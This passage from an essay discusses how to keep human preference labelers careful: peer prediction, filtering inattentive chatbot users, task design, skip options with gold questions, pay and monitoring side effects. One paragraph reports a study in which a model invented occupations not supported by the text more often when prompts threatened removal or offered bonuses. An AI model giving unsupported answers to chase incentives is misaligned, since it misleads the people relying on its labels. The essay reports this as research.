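How a client turns scores into money also matters. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) notes that the usual proofs assume each extra point is worth the same to a labeler. If the client pays a bonus only above a certain score, labelers will care about their chance of reaching it, and honesty may not maximize that chance.

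Researchers have also tried peer prediction on AI models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a model's answer earns a higher score if it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. Boredom doesn't reduce a language model's effort, so this work is a poor guide to how paid labelers would behave.

### Finding careful users

Gold questions and repeated comparisons are impractical for ordinary chatbot users, who ask their own questions and have no reason to judge the same answers twice. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest that when a chatbot asks a user which of two answers is better, one could come from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Users who read the answers should choose the stronger model's answer more often than users who click at random.

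If attentive people prefer the stronger model a share μ of the time, a user whose attentiveness is η, from 0 to 1, chooses it with probability

1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

When μ is 74%, as it was for one pair of models in the study, fully attentive users choose the stronger model 74% of the time, half-attentive users 62% and random clickers 50%. With 50 choices per person, we can fairly easily tell fully attentive users from random clickers, but users in between are harder to classify. Cai and Li used an algorithm that alternates between estimating how attentive each user is and estimating how attentiveness varies across all users.

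In a simulation of 400 users who made 50 choices each, keeping the 80% who seemed most attentive improved the trained model. With the 74% pair, its win rate against the original model rose from 60% to 64%. Selecting users by their true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%. When both answers came from the same model, the filter made no difference, since there was no stronger model to prefer.

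The simulated users were either attentive or random, as the method assumes. A real user might prefer the short, plain answers that a weaker model tends to write. If they choose the weaker model half the time, they will look like a random clicker, and the developer will discard their votes. Cai and Li assume in their main analysis that all attentive users prefer the stronger model equally often, and they suggest grouping users when this isn't true.

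### Making shortcuts less tempting

Developers can also change the task itself. Eckman and colleagues recommend several changes based on survey research, and this is the evidence they cite for some of them:

| Change | Evidence from labeling | Evidence from surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Put each question on its own screen | Labelers reported more hate speech, and models trained on the labels did better | People consider each option more carefully, but may agree too readily |
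| Offer a "don't know" option | Few labelers used it, and the labels hardly changed | Researchers disagree about whether it improves answers |
| Warn people who answer too quickly | None | People slowed down and didn't quit early |
| Put definitions in the question itself | None | People often ignore links and pop-up notes |
| Keep sessions short | Labelers flagged fewer tweets later on, for unclear reasons | People take more shortcuts as a questionnaire gets longer |

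A developer has good reason to try the last three, but the evidence doesn't show how much they would improve preference labels. Eckman and colleagues also suggest testing instructions on a few people first, as survey researchers do, to see whether those people understand the questions the same way. Otherwise, labelers may take shortcuts because they don't know what the client wants.

Placing the two answers at random is the easiest change to justify, because it stops people who always click on one side from favoring either model. Shuffling the order of the comparisons also helps, since tired labelers won't all reach the same items last. Neither change makes labelers more careful, and shuffling the order conflicts with active learning, in which software chooses the next item by how useful it would be for training.

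Hourly pay removes the main financial reason to rush. In the planet-hunting experiment, workers paid by the minute found slightly more dips than those paid per graph. But hourly pay also rewards working slowly, so a client might combine it with a modest accuracy bonus.

In *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, Hagendorff and Fabi also worry that paying per summary puts labelers under time pressure. Their advice to tell labelers what the work is for is based on Rogstadius and colleagues' malaria experiment. Explaining the purpose costs almost nothing, but judging by the larger experiment on tumor cells, it is more likely to keep people working than to make them read more closely.

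Hagendorff and Fabi emphasize practice more. They suggest that labelers start with tricky examples, such as wordy summaries or ones that copy the original, and get feedback after each. Labelers could begin the actual task once they have rated at least ten examples within one point of an expert's rating on a six-point scale. Hagendorff and Fabi did not test this proposal, but OpenAI's labelers, who agreed closely with its researchers, had similar training.

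### Letting labelers say they can't judge

Labelers who don't understand an answer have to guess unless the client lets them skip it. Some clients worry that labelers will use a "cannot judge" button to avoid work, and those on a piece rate might well do so if they are paid the same for skipped items as for completed ones. But if they are paid nothing for skipped items, they have a reason to guess.

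A client can use gold questions to make skipping worthwhile only when a labeler is unsure, an approach that Shah and Zhou developed in 2016. In a simple version, a correct answer to a gold question earns one point, a wrong answer loses three and a skipped question earns nothing. Someone who thinks they have a probability p of being right should answer only if

p − 3(1 − p) > 0

which means p has to be more than 75%. This suits questions of fact. On a question of taste, a labeler might skip because they think the client disagrees with them.

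AI labelers can also respond to incentives, at least when a prompt mentions them. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) gave three models short texts about people with famous names and asked for each person's occupation. When a text didn't mention an occupation, the right label was "cannot determine". GPT-5.6 Luna gave the famous person's occupation in 17.0% of these cases. That rate rose by 8.7 percentage points when the prompt warned that inaccurate annotators would be removed, and by 12.4 points when it promised a bonus for specific answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly ever made this mistake under any of the prompts.

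### Better tools and information

Motivated labelers may still need help to do good work. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave labelers a language model's notes on each comparison. The notes covered the type of task, how controversial it was, what users would want from a good answer and how to judge that particular case. Labelers had to use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They could also consult chatbots but not rely on them completely, and they remained responsible for the final choice.

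The best reward model trained on the resulting data outperformed every existing open reward model across seven benchmarks. This doesn't show how much the tools helped the labelers, because software selected most of the 26 million training comparisons without human help. Liu, Zeng and colleagues ran experiments with parts of their process removed and concluded that both the human labels and the detailed instructions mattered.

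Even a motivated labeler can't check some claims without help, so the tools address a problem that extra pay can't solve. A chatbot can help a labeler check a calculation, but a careless labeler can use it to get the whole answer. The rule against relying on it completely is hard to enforce if the client sees only the final choice.

### Side effects

Close monitoring may reduce the motivation it is supposed to protect. If Deci was right that people lose interest when they feel controlled, labelers who know that any question could be a test may come to care only about passing the tests. None of these studies of gold questions measured whether this happens.

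Feedback might help, since Deci's participants stayed interested when praise made them feel competent. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest telling labelers how they did on each quality check. But this reveals which items were checks, so the client would need to keep adding new ones. Recording how long people spend on each screen, or how they move the mouse, can help identify careless work, but Eckman and colleagues warn that it raises privacy concerns.

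Filters can also make labelers look more reliable by removing people who disagree. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed about 95% of the time after discussing their comparisons, but Hagendorff and Fabi caution that people often move toward a group's view because they want to conform. A client that selects, trains and pays labelers for agreement may produce the same conformity on a larger scale. Before discarding labels, the client could check whether the people who gave them are consistent, or belong to a group whose views it would otherwise miss.

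Bonuses also shift risk onto workers. The careful labeler who passes the ten-question test 93% of the time would still lose the bonus three or four times a year if the client tested them every week. Those losses are tolerable if the bonus is extra income, but much less so if the worker needs it for rent.

For the same reason, the weak effect of flat pay on accuracy doesn't justify low pay. Most of the experiments lasted minutes and paid people who could leave whenever they liked, so they are weak evidence about people who label full-time and can't cover their bills. Lower pay can also hurt the developer. In Auer and colleagues' study, far fewer workers came back for a second session at the lowest rates, and in Yin and colleagues' study, workers did worse after their bonus was cut. Labelers also need a decent wage to live on, whether or not it makes their labels more accurate.
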